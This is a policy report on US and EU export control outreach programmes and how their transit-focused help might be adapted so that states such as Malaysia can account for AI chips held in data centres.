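# Export control outreach to transit states as a model for tracking AI chips

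## What is export control outreach, and why does it bear on AI chips?

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked parliament how the United States could expect Malaysia to enforce US controls on Nvidia's AI chips "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their sale to Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it added a licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in these five countries. Diversion means that goods reach a user, use or country that the exporter's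 licence or the law does not allow. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. It can write rules for chips in Malaysia, but it has no customs officers there.

That difficulty is much older than AI chips, and governments have a standard response to it called export control outreach, in which one government, or the European Union, helps another build and run controls on trade in sensitive goods. Advisers help draft the law, set up a licensing office and train the customs officers who look for the goods. The United States has given such help since the 1990s, chiefly through the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme (EXBS). The EU has given it since 2004, through what it now calls the Partner-to-Partner programme (EU P2P).

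### What a licence does

Export control law begins with a control list, which names goods by their technical properties. *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items*, a handbook from the EU programme (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024), describes how states take their lists wholly or partly from four groups of supplier countries, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The EU merges the four groups' lists into one, and so many other countries have copied it that it has become the de facto world standard. Most systems add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use.

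An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a particular buyer or, for broader licences, to several. The exporter submits a description of the item, the quantity, the commercial papers and usually a certificate in which the end user declares who will use the goods and for what. The government then runs mechanical checks, such as whether the item is on the control list and whether the rules cover the destination. It also has to make judgments, such as how the sale fits its foreign policy and whether a promise not to pass the goods on is credible.

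The permission may also come with conditions. A January 2026 US rule on chips for China (Federal Register, 2026) required the exporter to certify that the recipient had adequate security procedures and that the chips would undergo independent testing in the United States.

A licensing officer decides before the goods move, based on documents about a buyer in a country where the officer has no powers. Once the goods arrive, the exporting state's customs service cannot open the crate and its police cannot question the owner. Its officials may ask to visit the premises to see whether the goods are there (an end-use check), but they need the local government's consent.

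US export law applies in places where US officials cannot enforce it. The November rule includes a control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that this control covers later sales and changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original export. But a licence requirement produces a record only when someone complies with it, and a reseller who intends to send servers to a barred buyer does not apply for a licence.

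Exporting states rely on the buyer's government. According to Michel and colleagues, supplier states commonly make the first export conditional on an assurance that any later export will meet the same standard of security. They also expect the importing state to identify the end user in an official act, which assumes that it monitors its own firms to some degree. Such an assurance is unreliable if the government has no licensing office and no trained customs officers, and outreach exists largely to help governments give assurances they can uphold.

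### The journey of one server

Suppose an assembler builds a server with eight AI chips and sells it to a distributor abroad, whose customer has a data centre in a third country.

The server leaves by air. At a hub airport, handlers move the crate from one aircraft to another, which is called transshipment. If a lorry had instead carried it across the hub country between border posts, customs would have treated the movement as transit, which the World Customs Organization's *Specific Annex E* describes as carriage from an office of entry to an office of exit. "Transit" is also used more loosely to cover both. In either case, nobody in the hub country buys or unpacks the server, and officials there may know of it only from a line on a cargo manifest.

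The distributor keeps its stock in a free trade zone, an area where traders can store and repack goods without paying import duty. A state may enforce its export controls there as anywhere else, although many people think such zones lie outside the law of the country around them. The Revised Kyoto Convention, an international agreement on customs procedures, places goods in a free zone outside the customs territory only "insofar as import duties and taxes are concerned", as WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization (WCO), points out. In practice, enforcement is often weaker in the zones. *Free Trade Zones, Trans-shipment and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025), by the secretariat of the wildlife trade convention CITES, cites WCO research which found that customs services play a limited role there because they lack sufficient authority.

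When the distributor ships the server on to its customer, it makes a re-export, which means the goods leave a country that had earlier imported them. Technicians install the server in the data centre, and as far as the licensing officer in the first country can tell, nothing has gone wrong.

The server's journey may continue after it reaches the data centre. Two years later, the data centre may sell it to a firm across town. BIS calls this an in-country transfer, and it generates no customs declaration because the server crosses no border. The new owner may then send the server to China, which is another re-export and, if the US licence forbids it, a diversion. A Chinese company may also use the server over the internet while it stays in the data centre, which is the arrangement the November 2026 rule mainly addresses. Diversion happens through transit, transshipment and re-export, which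 are ordinary and mostly lawful trade, so an officer who looks at a single leg of the journey may find nothing wrong.

Recent cases follow this pattern closely. In Malaysia, investigators have had to reconstruct the chips' journey after the event. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade ministry and customs department were trying to establish whether chips imported by the Singapore company Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate had later left for other countries. Malaysian police had by then spent a year and a half on a related inquiry into whether smugglers had used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In May 2026, US authorities alleged that a Bangkok firm had helped divert Nvidia-powered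 servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*.

### The legal ground: Resolution 1540

Until 2004, few international rules required governments to control the goods passing through their ports. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bound their members, but the supplier clubs' guidelines on dual-use trade were voluntary, and most states belonged to none of the clubs. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which binds every state. The Council's immediate concern was that terrorists and smugglers might obtain weapons of mass destruction or the means to make them.

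Paragraph 3(d) of the resolution requires each state to maintain "effective national export and trans-shipment controls". These must include laws on export, transit, transshipment and re-export; controls on end users and on the financing and transport of such trade; and penalties for violations. Paragraph 3(c) also requires border controls and police work against trafficking. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), from the UN crime research institute UNICRI, describes the aim as securing an item over its whole life, from production to end user. Paragraph 7 recognises that some states lack the laws, experience or money to do this, and invites others to help those that ask.

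American outreach began well before the resolution, but afterwards an adviser from Washington or Brussels could point to a duty that the partner country already had, so complying looked less like a favour to a foreign power. Michel and colleagues add that the resolution made the supplier clubs more respectable. Developing countries had long regarded them as something close to cartels, but the clubs' lists now offered a ready way to meet a UN obligation whose text is vague about how to comply.

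Resolution 1540 is a weaker legal basis for controlling AI chips. The UN Security Council confined it to weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and "related materials", which it defined as listed items that could be used to design, develop, produce or use such weapons. A listed chip arguably qualifies, because it could in principle help to design a weapon, and BIS cites weapons of mass destruction among its reasons for the November rule. But the resolution is aimed at non-state actors, while the US chip controls are aimed at companies headquartered in China and certain other states. A government that declined to police the onward trade in AI servers would probably not be in breach of the resolution. Still, the resolution gave many states a reason to build licensing offices and train customs officers, and they can choose to use both for chips.

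### What leaves and what is present

The resolution's second gap matters more for the minister's question. Its trade paragraphs cover goods leaving or passing through a country. As Michel and colleagues note, they do not require a state to control imports or trade within its own borders, so such controls are voluntary. Morocco controls imports of dual-use goods. The Philippines goes further and controls the "re-assignment" of imported dual-use goods from one holder to another inside the country. Its officials find it hard to physically check goods as they move between islands. Elsewhere, a government can fully meet its duties under paragraphs 3(c) and 3(d) without knowing how many controlled machines are on its territory.

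This gap is tolerable for a transit state, which goods pass through on their way elsewhere. Its officials mainly need to know what is leaving, where it is going and whether the sender has permission. In the server's journey, officials at the hub airport have no interest in the server after the second aircraft takes off.

A host state, where chips are installed in data centres, has to know which chips it has. They may stay for years, change hands without crossing a border and serve customers on another continent. Malaysia is both a transit state and a host state, but its law has so far dealt mainly with transit. Its July 2025 permit covers the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to Fulcrum. It does not cover an importer who brings in a thousand servers and leaves them in Johor.

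Behind the two roles lie two different tasks. Export controls judge transactions: someone proposes to send certain goods to a certain buyer, and an official permits or forbids it. Accounting tracks a stock, meaning the quantity of something that exists in a place at a given time. The arithmetic is that of any warehouse:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + imports − re-exports − chips retired

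Suppose a host state's data centres hold 10,000 AI chips in January. Over the year companies import 4,000, re-export 500 under licence and scrap 200, so 13,300 should remain. Inspectors count 12,900, which leaves 400 chips, or fifty servers like the one above, unaccounted for. The licensing office may have done its work perfectly and still know nothing about them, because nobody applied for a licence to send them abroad. The loss is discovered only because someone recorded the imports and someone else later counted the chips. Sales between data centres inside the country don't change the national total, but they change which company must produce the chips at the next count, so the record has to include them too. In this report, a chip ledger is a running record of chips imported, held, transferred, re-exported and retired.

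Accounting has its own limits. A count reveals a loss after it has happened, whereas refusing a licence may stop the shipment. A complete count also doesn't prove that anyone obeyed the rules, since every chip may be in its rack while a forbidden customer uses it. The November rule shows how far the two tasks depend on each other. Its control on remote access applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold, which Morrison Foerster give as an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12,000,000. Because that figure is a total across machines, an official checking it must find out which chips a site contains and who is using them, and cannot learn either from old export licences.

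Paragraph 3(a) of the resolution also requires states to "account for and secure" weapons-related items in production, use, storage or transport. A summary by Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists this duty alongside the one on export controls. The two duties have not had equal weight in outreach. Michel and colleagues list the EU programme's subjects as legal frameworks, licensing, customs enforcement, investigation and prosecution, and contact with industry and universities, all of which concern the control of transactions.

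According to Fulcrum, a lack of institutional capacity holds back many Southeast Asian governments more than a lack of political will does. Several regulators do not have the expertise or resources to trace who owns a data centre's customers or to monitor what its chips are doing. Outreach programmes exist to build capacity, but for some thirty years they have built the kind a transit state needs to judge what leaves the country. It is an open question whether similar help could enable a host state to account for the chips within its borders.

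## How does the US programme help other governments control trade?

EXBS grew out of the break-up of the Soviet Union. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited nuclear weapons in 1991 and had to stop sensitive goods from leaking abroad. The United States began helping all four in the early 1990s. The National Academy of Sciences' *Proliferation Concerns*, published in 1997, reviewed two kinds of help. American experts helped nuclear sites guard and account for their plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and they helped the governments build export control systems, mostly by working on regulation and enforcement. The United States therefore already treated securing nuclear material and controlling its trade as separate jobs. EXBS, which was running by 1998, works on export controls.

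### From source countries to transit hubs

The programme's budget grew from $3 million in fiscal year 1998 to about $40 million in fiscal year 2008, when it had funds for work in over 50 countries, according to a 2008 EXBS fact sheet. Spread evenly, the 2008 budget comes to less than $800,000 a country.

EXBS expanded to more countries as its budget grew. At first it concentrated on "source countries", where a smuggler might obtain weapons material, chiefly Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. It then expanded along the likely smuggling routes through Eastern and Central Europe, the Balkans, the Caucasus and Central Asia. By 2008 it was also working with countries that had large transshipment hubs in the Mediterranean, the Middle East, North Africa and East and Southeast Asia. It held a global seminar on transshipment in Bangkok in 2006 and a conference with Morocco on the same subject in Tangier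 in 2008. *Securing Emerging Technologies and Their Supply Chains* (2023), a State Department call for proposals worth $6.5 million, listed better regulation of transit and transshipment as one of seven objectives for the programme's trade control work.

The programme's purpose has also shifted. In 2008 the State Department justified EXBS mainly by the danger of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The 2023 call still aimed to prevent proliferation but added threats from Russia and China, in particular China's "Military-Civil Fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology serves the armed forces. These additions took part of the programme beyond Resolution 1540. A partner government that accepts the help may therefore be carrying out American policy towards China as well as meeting its own UN obligations.

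### The five areas of work

A December 2008 State Department brochure on EXBS divides the work into five "core pillars": laws and regulations, licensing, enforcement, government-industry cooperation, and interagency coordination. The department offered nearly 100 kinds of training and other activities under these pillars.

The programme starts work on laws and regulations early, because officials cannot refuse a licence unless the law requires one. American experts review a partner's existing rules and help to draft new ones. By 2008 they had helped dozens of countries write and implement comprehensive export control laws. The State Department still tracks this work by counting countries, and its 2023 objectives include increasing the number that have trade control laws with penalties and the number that have put a control list into effect.

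To help governments with licensing, EXBS pays for technical training, exchanges with officials elsewhere and workshops on how to organise a licensing office. It also supplies equipment and licensing software called Tracker. Such software records applications and decisions, which is useful to a government that previously kept no record of them.

Most of the hardware EXBS provides is for enforcement. It has given X-ray machines to some transshipment countries in the Mediterranean and the Middle East so they can screen cargo at their main ports. Other partners have received border sensors, vehicles, radios and modular buildings for remote posts. The training ranges from inspecting ships to investigating smugglers. According to the fact sheet, this help enabled governments in Central and Eastern Europe to seize stolen radioactive material, along with a good deal of narcotics and other contraband.

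Those successes apply only partly to AI chips. Detectors can find radioactive material, but a server in a crate emits nothing unusual, and an X-ray image cannot show whether the server's owner has permission to send it to China. Courses in commodity identification, which teach officers to recognise controlled goods, are closer to what a chip inspector would need.

Governments work with industry because exporters know their goods and customers better than officials do. EXBS helps governments explain the rules to companies, and by 2008 it had begun giving companies software and training to help them comply. The same approach could reach the distributors and data centre operators that hold AI chips, if local law set rules for them to follow.

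Interagency coordination matters because a trade ministry handles licences, customs officers inspect shipments, and the police run any investigation. EXBS trains customs officers and border guards to inspect vehicles together, encourages agencies to form joint working groups, and promotes licensing software that several agencies can use. Joint investigations such as Malaysia's inquiry into Megaspeed depend on this kind of coordination.

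The brochure defines trade controls as covering imports as well as exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment. A government's request for help with import records would therefore fall within EXBS's own description of its field. But none of the five areas includes counting the controlled goods already in a country, which the separate nuclear programmes took on in the 1990s.

### How a partnership runs

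A partnership starts with diplomacy and an assessment. According to *Office of Export Controls Cooperation (ISN/ECC)*, a mission statement for the State Department office that then ran EXBS, its officers are responsible for leading delegations to foreign capitals to begin assistance and for assessing how well the partner's export control system works. A country may have a good law but nobody to administer it, or capable customs officers but no control list to enforce.

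The office then sets priorities and plans the spending. It chairs a working group of US agencies, which is meant to keep the Energy and Commerce Departments, for example, from offering the same training. The broad plan has to become a list of specific tasks. For a call that closed in July 2026, bidders had to submit a two-page statement of work for each strand, a detailed budget and a monitoring plan with indicators, according to *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026), an entry on Sweetspot, a site that tracks government tenders.

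In 2008 more than 20 EXBS advisers worked at US embassies, where they helped to coordinate and carry out the programme. Many of the experts who teach come only for a workshop or consultation, so a resident adviser can follow up with the ministry after they leave. The local presence can be limited, though. In Mexico, the programme has a small embassy staff with no formal duty to monitor its awards, according to the State Department OIG's *Evaluation of Fraud Risks Associated With the U.S. Department of State's Security* (2026). Officials in Washington manage the awards.

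Other US agencies do much of the work in Mexico. In January 2026 the bureau that now runs EXBS had 51 active awards there, worth about $13.3 million. Agreements with other US agencies made up 24 of the awards and about $9 million, or two-thirds, of the money. The figures include some of the bureau's other nonproliferation work, but they fit EXBS's long-standing practice of borrowing specialists from other agencies, such as licensing specialists from the Commerce Department and border specialists from Homeland Security. Most of the programmes in Mexico provided training and no equipment.

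Contractors supply much of the remaining expertise. CRDF Global, a US non-profit, received $2.25 million over two years to provide 24 American and international experts on subjects such as legal drafting, licensing and enforcement. It expected them to review laws, design courses and advise officials in over two dozen countries. The State Department can add its own specialists to a contractor's team and pay for their travel separately.

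The office has a continuing duty to assess partners' systems, so it can return to its first findings and see which gaps remain. For example, a country that passes a new law may turn out to have no licensing office, and the next round of help can address that.

The programme is meant to leave each partner country able to detect, investigate and prosecute illegal transfers by itself. Once the State Department judges that a partner can do this, it has no reason to keep funding that partner. The brochure's world map marks the countries that were already former partners by December 2008, but it does not show which of them had left because they no longer needed help and which, if any, had left for other reasons.

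### After the 2025 aid cuts

On 24 January 2025 the State Department froze new funding for almost all foreign assistance, except for emergency food programmes and military aid to Israel and Egypt, according to the Associated Press' *State Department freezes new funding for nearly all U.S. aid programs worldwide* (2025). The department also ordered most existing aid projects to stop work (Elcano Royal Institute, *America adrift*). EXBS is funded by foreign assistance, and neither exception covered it.

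The programme survived the freeze, although it may well have lost projects and staff as a result. By 3 July 2025 the State Department was again seeking contractors, this time to help "key economies" keep advanced technology from the Chinese Communist Party. Its new call, *Impeding MCF Through STCs* (2025), offered two awards of between $1.4 million and $5.9 million each and was at least as ambitious as the programme's earlier work.

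EXBS moved to the new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation in July 2025, when the State Department merged the bureau that had run the programme with the arms control bureau. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced a reorganisation in April that would include the merger and cut the department's US-based staff by 15 per cent, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who oversees the new bureau, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026) that the two earlier bureaus had often been at odds. He listed helping partner countries to screen foreign investment among the new bureau's achievements, and investment screening now appears in several EXBS calls.

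Congress approved $8.9 billion in international security assistance for fiscal year 2026, 1 per cent more than the year before and 45 per cent more than the White House had requested, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*. The EXBS programme draws on one part of this, an account for nonproliferation, counter-terrorism and demining. The account received $870 million, of which $95 million is reserved for the International Atomic Energy Agency and $265 million for destroying conventional weapons, according to a statement in the Congressional Record (2026). The statement gives no figure for EXBS within the remaining $510 million, so the account's total gives little indication of what the programme can spend.

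### From chip factories to AI chips

The programme's work on semiconductors in Southeast Asia predates the current dispute over Nvidia's chips. Grantexec's *Securing Microelectronics Supply Chain in Singapore and Malaysia*, an entry on a grant-listing site, describes a $493,339 project from the State Department's nonproliferation bureau. The project's stated aims are trade controls that meet international standards and officials who can detect and prosecute illegal transfers. These match the aims of the 2023 EXBS call almost word for word.

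A project for the Philippines and Vietnam followed in March 2024. The State Department issued it under the EXBS programme number, according to HigherGov's *Strategic Trade Facilitation in Southeast Asia* (2024), and Grantexec's *Strategic Trade Facilitation in Southeast Asia* (2024) puts the award at $1,602,372. The project aimed to strengthen both countries' rules on semiconductor technology and help companies prevent diversion. It paid particular attention to "intangible technology transfer", meaning know-how sent by email or carried abroad by an engineer, according to TheShareWay's *Strategic Trade Facilitation in Southeast Asia*. This was a change from the programme's early days. American reviewers who visited the former Soviet Union in May 1996 found that technical data had a much lower priority than materials and goods, according to the National Research Council's *Systems for Controlling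 Exports of Militarily Sensitive Items* (1997).

The CHIPS Act of 2022, best known for subsidising American chip factories, also created a fund to make semiconductor supply chains abroad more secure. The EXBS office used the fund for at least one competition, according to a State Department notice. In *Protecting Semiconductor and CHIPS Technology*, another State Department office that works on proliferation offered another $5 million from the fund, with Vietnam among its priorities. One suggested project was to train policymakers and police to prevent the re-export of advanced US chips to military users.

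Most of this work treated partner countries as places that make chips. The 2023 EXBS call, for example, set aside $1,481,000 for research on the semiconductor industry in partner countries. The contractor was to map chip design, manufacture, testing and packaging, then examine company ownership and export controls in the 20 most important markets. Those controls covered chipmaking equipment and design software as well as some leading-edge chips. A country worried about its factories can learn what technology could leak out of them without finding out how many finished Nvidia processors are in its data centres.

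The June 2026 call addresses Malaysia's present difficulty more directly. The State Department's *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026) offered a single award of $2,441,589 for work in Asia and Europe. For Malaysia, Cambodia and the Philippines, it cites the risk that weak or incomplete export controls and investment screening could allow diversion of dual-use goods, advanced technologies and critical minerals. For Taiwan, the concern is persistent networks that exploit gaps in supply-chain, financial and logistics controls. Sweetspot's listing of the call also includes work in Türkiye and Ukraine. An even split would give each of the six about $400,000.

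That could pay for some expert drafting and a series of courses for Malaysia, but it would not go far towards equipping an inspectorate. Officials might learn from investment screening who is behind a new data centre, which is part of what they want to know, but they would not get an inventory of the machines inside.

Help was also unlikely to arrive quickly. Applications closed on 20 July 2026. In 2023 the department allowed about five months between the deadline and the selection of winners. At that pace, it would have been choosing a contractor for Malaysia at about the time the trade minister spoke in parliament.

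Other calls from the summer of 2026 fill some of the gaps. The State Department's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion* (2026) offers $5,901,000 for training export control authorities to analyse trade data and for building a smartphone app that frontline officers can use to identify controlled goods. The department's *Export Controls and Investment Screening for Critical Minerals Supply Chain* (2026) offers $5,409,250 for controls on critical minerals, more than twice the amount in the call that includes Malaysia.

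The bureau's most direct offer to countries that host AI chips went to the Gulf. Grantable's *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion* (2026) reproduces a funding call worth $4,032,350, part of which would help Gulf governments enforce the conditions on US licences for AI technology. These conditions can apply long after delivery, so a government that helps enforce them has to pay attention to chips after they arrive. The same call also covers Southeast Asia, but the task there is to strengthen export controls and oversight of free trade zones, which is work for transit states.

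A bill before Congress, introduced in May by Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas, would extend the programme's remit in a similar direction. The *Strategic Export Controls and Border Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would authorise an office in the new bureau to help partners regulate the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of sensitive goods. To regulate transfers inside its borders, a partner government would need to know who held the goods beforehand.

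## How does the EU programme differ?

The European Union began this work in 2004, about a decade after the United States, with four partner countries in South East Europe. The programme took the name Partner-to-Partner in 2016, and Lia Caponetti, in *Looking for the correlation between EU international trade policy*, counts 32 partners at about that time, including China. EU CBRN Risk Mitigation, an EU network for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, describes a programme of more than 30 countries in 12 regions. The EU Global Threats programme, which now presents the work, puts the number of countries above 50.

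According to Caponetti, the EU looks for partners that matter to its security policy and trade. It also considers whether a country makes dual-use goods or serves as a trading hub, whether other EU funds already operate there, and whether the government is willing. Transit states fit these criteria well.

The EU programme's money comes from NDICI – Global Europe, the EU's main fund for spending abroad from 2021 to 2027. The EU gives most of the work to two national agencies, BAFA and Expertise France. BAFA, the German office that decides export licences, has run outreach projects since 2006. BAFA and the German foreign ministry pay part of the cost of the EU projects, according to BAFA's *Outreach*. Expertise France, the French agency for international cooperation, leads a consortium that has included BAFA, the French licensing office, the University of Liège and King's College London.

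### Officials as advisers

The programme and the partner government start by agreeing on a roadmap, which is a plan of activities. In the Gulf, for instance, BAFA agreed action plans that could combine measures for one country with regional events. Programme staff visit the partner from time to time to update the roadmap.

The programme draws on about 200 experts, many of them serving officials from BAFA itself, other EU member states or other countries with established controls. A licensing officer who has to decide whether a buyer's story is credible can therefore ask someone who does the same job in Germany or France. The American programme also borrows officials but relies heavily on contractors as well, so the difference is one of degree.

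The teaching material is fairly standard. A brochure from Expertise France lists 23 introductory modules on topics such as catch-all controls, end-user verification, and transit and transshipment. Officials who already know the basics can take part in practical exercises on licensing, customs work or identifying goods. The programme can also place an expert in a partner's ministry temporarily. None of the 23 modules is about imports or goods already in the country.

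European advisers also make an economic case for controls. Expertise France's *European Union “Partner-to-Partner” Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods* directly links a country's appeal to foreign investors to the quality of its trade controls. It offers no figures but describes a plausible mechanism. When licensing officers in a supplier state decide on an application, they consider whether and how well the buyer's country controls re-exports, so a country with a working system should find it easier to buy sensitive machinery.

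### What copying the EU list achieves

The programme's most visible result is the spread of the EU control list. EU CBRN Risk Mitigation reports that more than 17 countries have formally adopted "some version" of it, and attributes this to the programme's work and its partners' engagement. It is hard to tell how much the programme contributed, because countries in South East Europe that hope to join the EU would have to adopt its export control regulation anyway.

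Adopting the EU list saves a small ministry much technical work. The list sorts goods into ten categories and gives each entry a number. Once a partner country puts the same entries into its own law, a German exporter, the customer abroad and the customs officers at both ends can all use the same number for a machine.

It can also bring in standards from supplier clubs to which the partner does not belong. Caponetti compared Kazakhstan, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with Jordan, which belonged to none of the clubs. In both countries the main achievement was a translation of the EU regulation and control list, into Russian and Arabic respectively. Both governments used the translations to update their national lists, and so adopted changes that the clubs had agreed. Jordan then prepared a correlation list, which matches control list entries to HS codes, the numbers that customs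 services worldwide use to classify goods. Customs officers need such a list because a declaration normally shows the HS code and not the control list number.

But a copied list goes out of date, because the EU amends its own every year. The 2025 version included items on which the clubs could not reach unanimity, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The 2026 update matters more for AI chips because, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), it adds some advanced computing chips and the electronic assemblies that contain them. Whether a particular Nvidia processor needs a licence depends on the technical limits in the entry. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the trade software company AEB's *Check your material master*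 (2026). A country that copied the list in 2022 does not control these items until it amends its own law, unless that law automatically adopts changes to the EU list.

Even a current control list determines only which goods need a licence. Each government decides who gets one, and EU member states often approve exports to China. In 2024 they authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with a quarter of the total by value. A partner could adopt the EU list word for word and still permit sales to Chinese companies that Washington forbids.

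Adoption also does not create an office to process applications. A host state that adopted the new chip entries would still have no record of the chips already in its data centres.

### A project in the Gulf and a global one

The EU provides help through numbered projects with fixed budgets and end dates. Project 089 covered the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon. BAFA ran it alone with €2 million from January 2022 to June 2025, including a one-year extension. That comes to about €63,000 a year for each country, enough for workshops, study visits and some legal advice.

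The results are hard to judge. The European Commission's *EU P2P Export Control Programme for Dual-use Goods* (2025) lists the adoption of control lists aligned with the EU's in "some partner countries", laws and procedures amended in line with the project's recommendations, and better communication between agencies in "some countries", but it does not name the countries. This matters because a new control list in the United Arab Emirates, a major re-export hub, would affect the chip trade far more than one in Lebanon.

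Project 103 is much wider, with 51 listed locations on four continents, including Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and seven other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Expertise France leads it with €6 million, from 1 December 2023 to 31 December 2026. Split evenly, that would be about €118,000 per location over the whole period. By the same rough calculation, EXBS had several times as much per country in 2008 alone.

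For this project, the EU Global Threats programme names specific countries. Morocco has completed its legal framework and now applies it, Moldova has updated its law, and Thailand has identified the companies that trade in dual-use goods. The programme also reports that control frameworks "are being elaborated in all ASEAN member states". That claim is loose, because Malaysia and the Philippines already had laws, which an earlier EU project was helping them enforce.

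Thailand's result comes closest to what Malaysia's trade minister said his government lacks. A government that knows which companies trade in controlled goods knows whom to ask for records, even if it does not know how many machines each company has bought or where they are.

The earlier project ran in Southeast Asia from 2021 to 2024, in countries with very different starting points. According to EU CBRN Risk Mitigation's *Project 090*, Laos passed its first law on dual-use trade in December 2023 with the programme's support, and Vietnam and Brunei were drafting theirs. In Thailand and Cambodia, the main result was that officials better understood why they might want a licensing system. The programme reported all these results itself, and they consist of laws, lists and awareness, not shipments stopped.

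Two regional strands of the programme were still running in December 2026: Project 103 and Project 105, the latter with a smaller group of partners in Central Asia, Mongolia and Pakistan. Both are due to end on 31 December. Neither includes any of the nine countries from Project 089, and the EU does not appear to have started a successor for them. European help to the Gulf therefore seems to have lapsed in mid-2025, about a year before the State Department offered Gulf governments help with AI technology.

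### European and American help compared

The two programmes teach much the same subjects but serve different political aims. One of EXBS's stated purposes is now to keep advanced technology from China. The EU presents its programme as helping other countries meet a UN obligation. The *Implementation Progress Report 2025* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), discusses the programme under Resolution 1540 and calls national export controls a central pillar of compliance. The programme's other stated aim is a "global level playing field", in which companies elsewhere face rules like those that bind European exporters.

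Caponetti doubts that security is the programme's first priority. She found that since 2004 the EU has tended to bring a country into its outreach programme before opening trade talks with it, and concluded that outreach helps "to prepare the playfield before the game". Her evidence, a pattern of dates and two case studies, cannot establish what officials in Brussels intended, but it gives some reason to think that European help has an agenda. The EU also works with other countries to stop companies from evading its restrictions on Russia, and a partner that trades heavily with Russia may find this as awkward as American requests about China.

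The programmes differ more clearly in equipment. EXBS has supplied X-ray machines, vehicles and radios. The activities listed for the EU projects are visits, courses, exercises, legal drafting and help with mapping industry, but no hardware. The closest they come is software. Under the EU Global Threats programme's *Project 105*, some partners in Central Asia have received help to use the EU's electronic licensing system. The lack of scanners matters little for AI chips, because a host state would have more use for a database and people to run it. The EU has at least some experience with databases.

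The EU promises its partners a "long-term perspective" and has kept that promise in South East Europe, where countries are still partners after more than twenty years. But the projects themselves last about three years, and in the Gulf one ended with nothing to follow it. Resident advisers have given EXBS some continuity, but it too is meant to end, and the aid freeze of January 2025 showed how exposed it is to politics in Washington. Neither model obviously suits a chip ledger, which someone would have to maintain for as long as the chips are in use.

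The EU sets its most explicit condition outside the outreach programme, in some of its agreements with other countries. The agreement with Georgia, for example, commits both sides to an effective system of national export controls, including controls on transit. Seven of the 18 partner countries that had signed agreements by about 2016 had accepted a clause of this kind. The clause seems to have made little difference, since Caponetti found very similar results in Kazakhstan, whose agreement contained it, and Jordan, whose agreement did not. The US government's strongest means of pressure is also separate from its outreach, but it is much more immediate, because BIS can refuse a licence for the chips themselves.

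A government that does not want to be seen enforcing US rules might therefore prefer to work with the EU. It could truthfully say that it was meeting a UN obligation using a list that many other countries use. The list now includes some advanced computing chips, so the government could control those without citing a US regulation. China was a partner in 2016, which suggests that governments did not regard the programme as anti-Chinese.

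There is little direct evidence, however, that governments choose between the programmes on this ground, and much evidence that they accept both. Vietnam drafted its law with help from both the EU and EXBS, and Jordan took legal advice from both on transit and transshipment. When Indonesia resumed activities with the EU after a break of several years, it did so at events held jointly with EXBS, which suggests that the American connection had not been the obstacle. European help also has a limit, however tactfully it is given, because a host state that wants Nvidia's chips has to satisfy Washington, and controls built to the EU's standard may not be enough.

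The two programmes already coordinate closely in Southeast Asia, the region where this matters most. The EU set up a twice-yearly meeting for providers of export control assistance there. The United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Britain, Germany and Singapore take part, as do the World Customs Organization and the UN's disarmament office. Singapore both gives and receives assistance. It helped the EU draft Brunei's first export control law, and it is also one of the locations of Project 103. Malaysia could take a request for help with chip records to this group, rather than to Washington alone.

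## How does a transit state set up a licensing office?

Outside advisers can supply model laws, trainers and software, but a licensing office gets its powers from its own country's parliament and ministers. Michel and colleagues point out that no treaty or supplier club offers an exact checklist of what an export control system must contain. But the systems they describe have much the same parts, and most of these depend on the ones before them.

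### The legal parts, in order

A transit state first needs a law that covers much more than exports. Singapore's general trade law already regulated imports and exports of military goods when the government decided in 2002 to control dual-use goods as well. The resulting Strategic Goods (Control) Act applies to export, transshipment, transit and the electronic transmission of technology. It also covers brokering (arranging a sale between other parties), so a dealer in Singapore may have to register even if the goods never enter the port. A transit state's law should also state explicitly that it applies in free trade zones.

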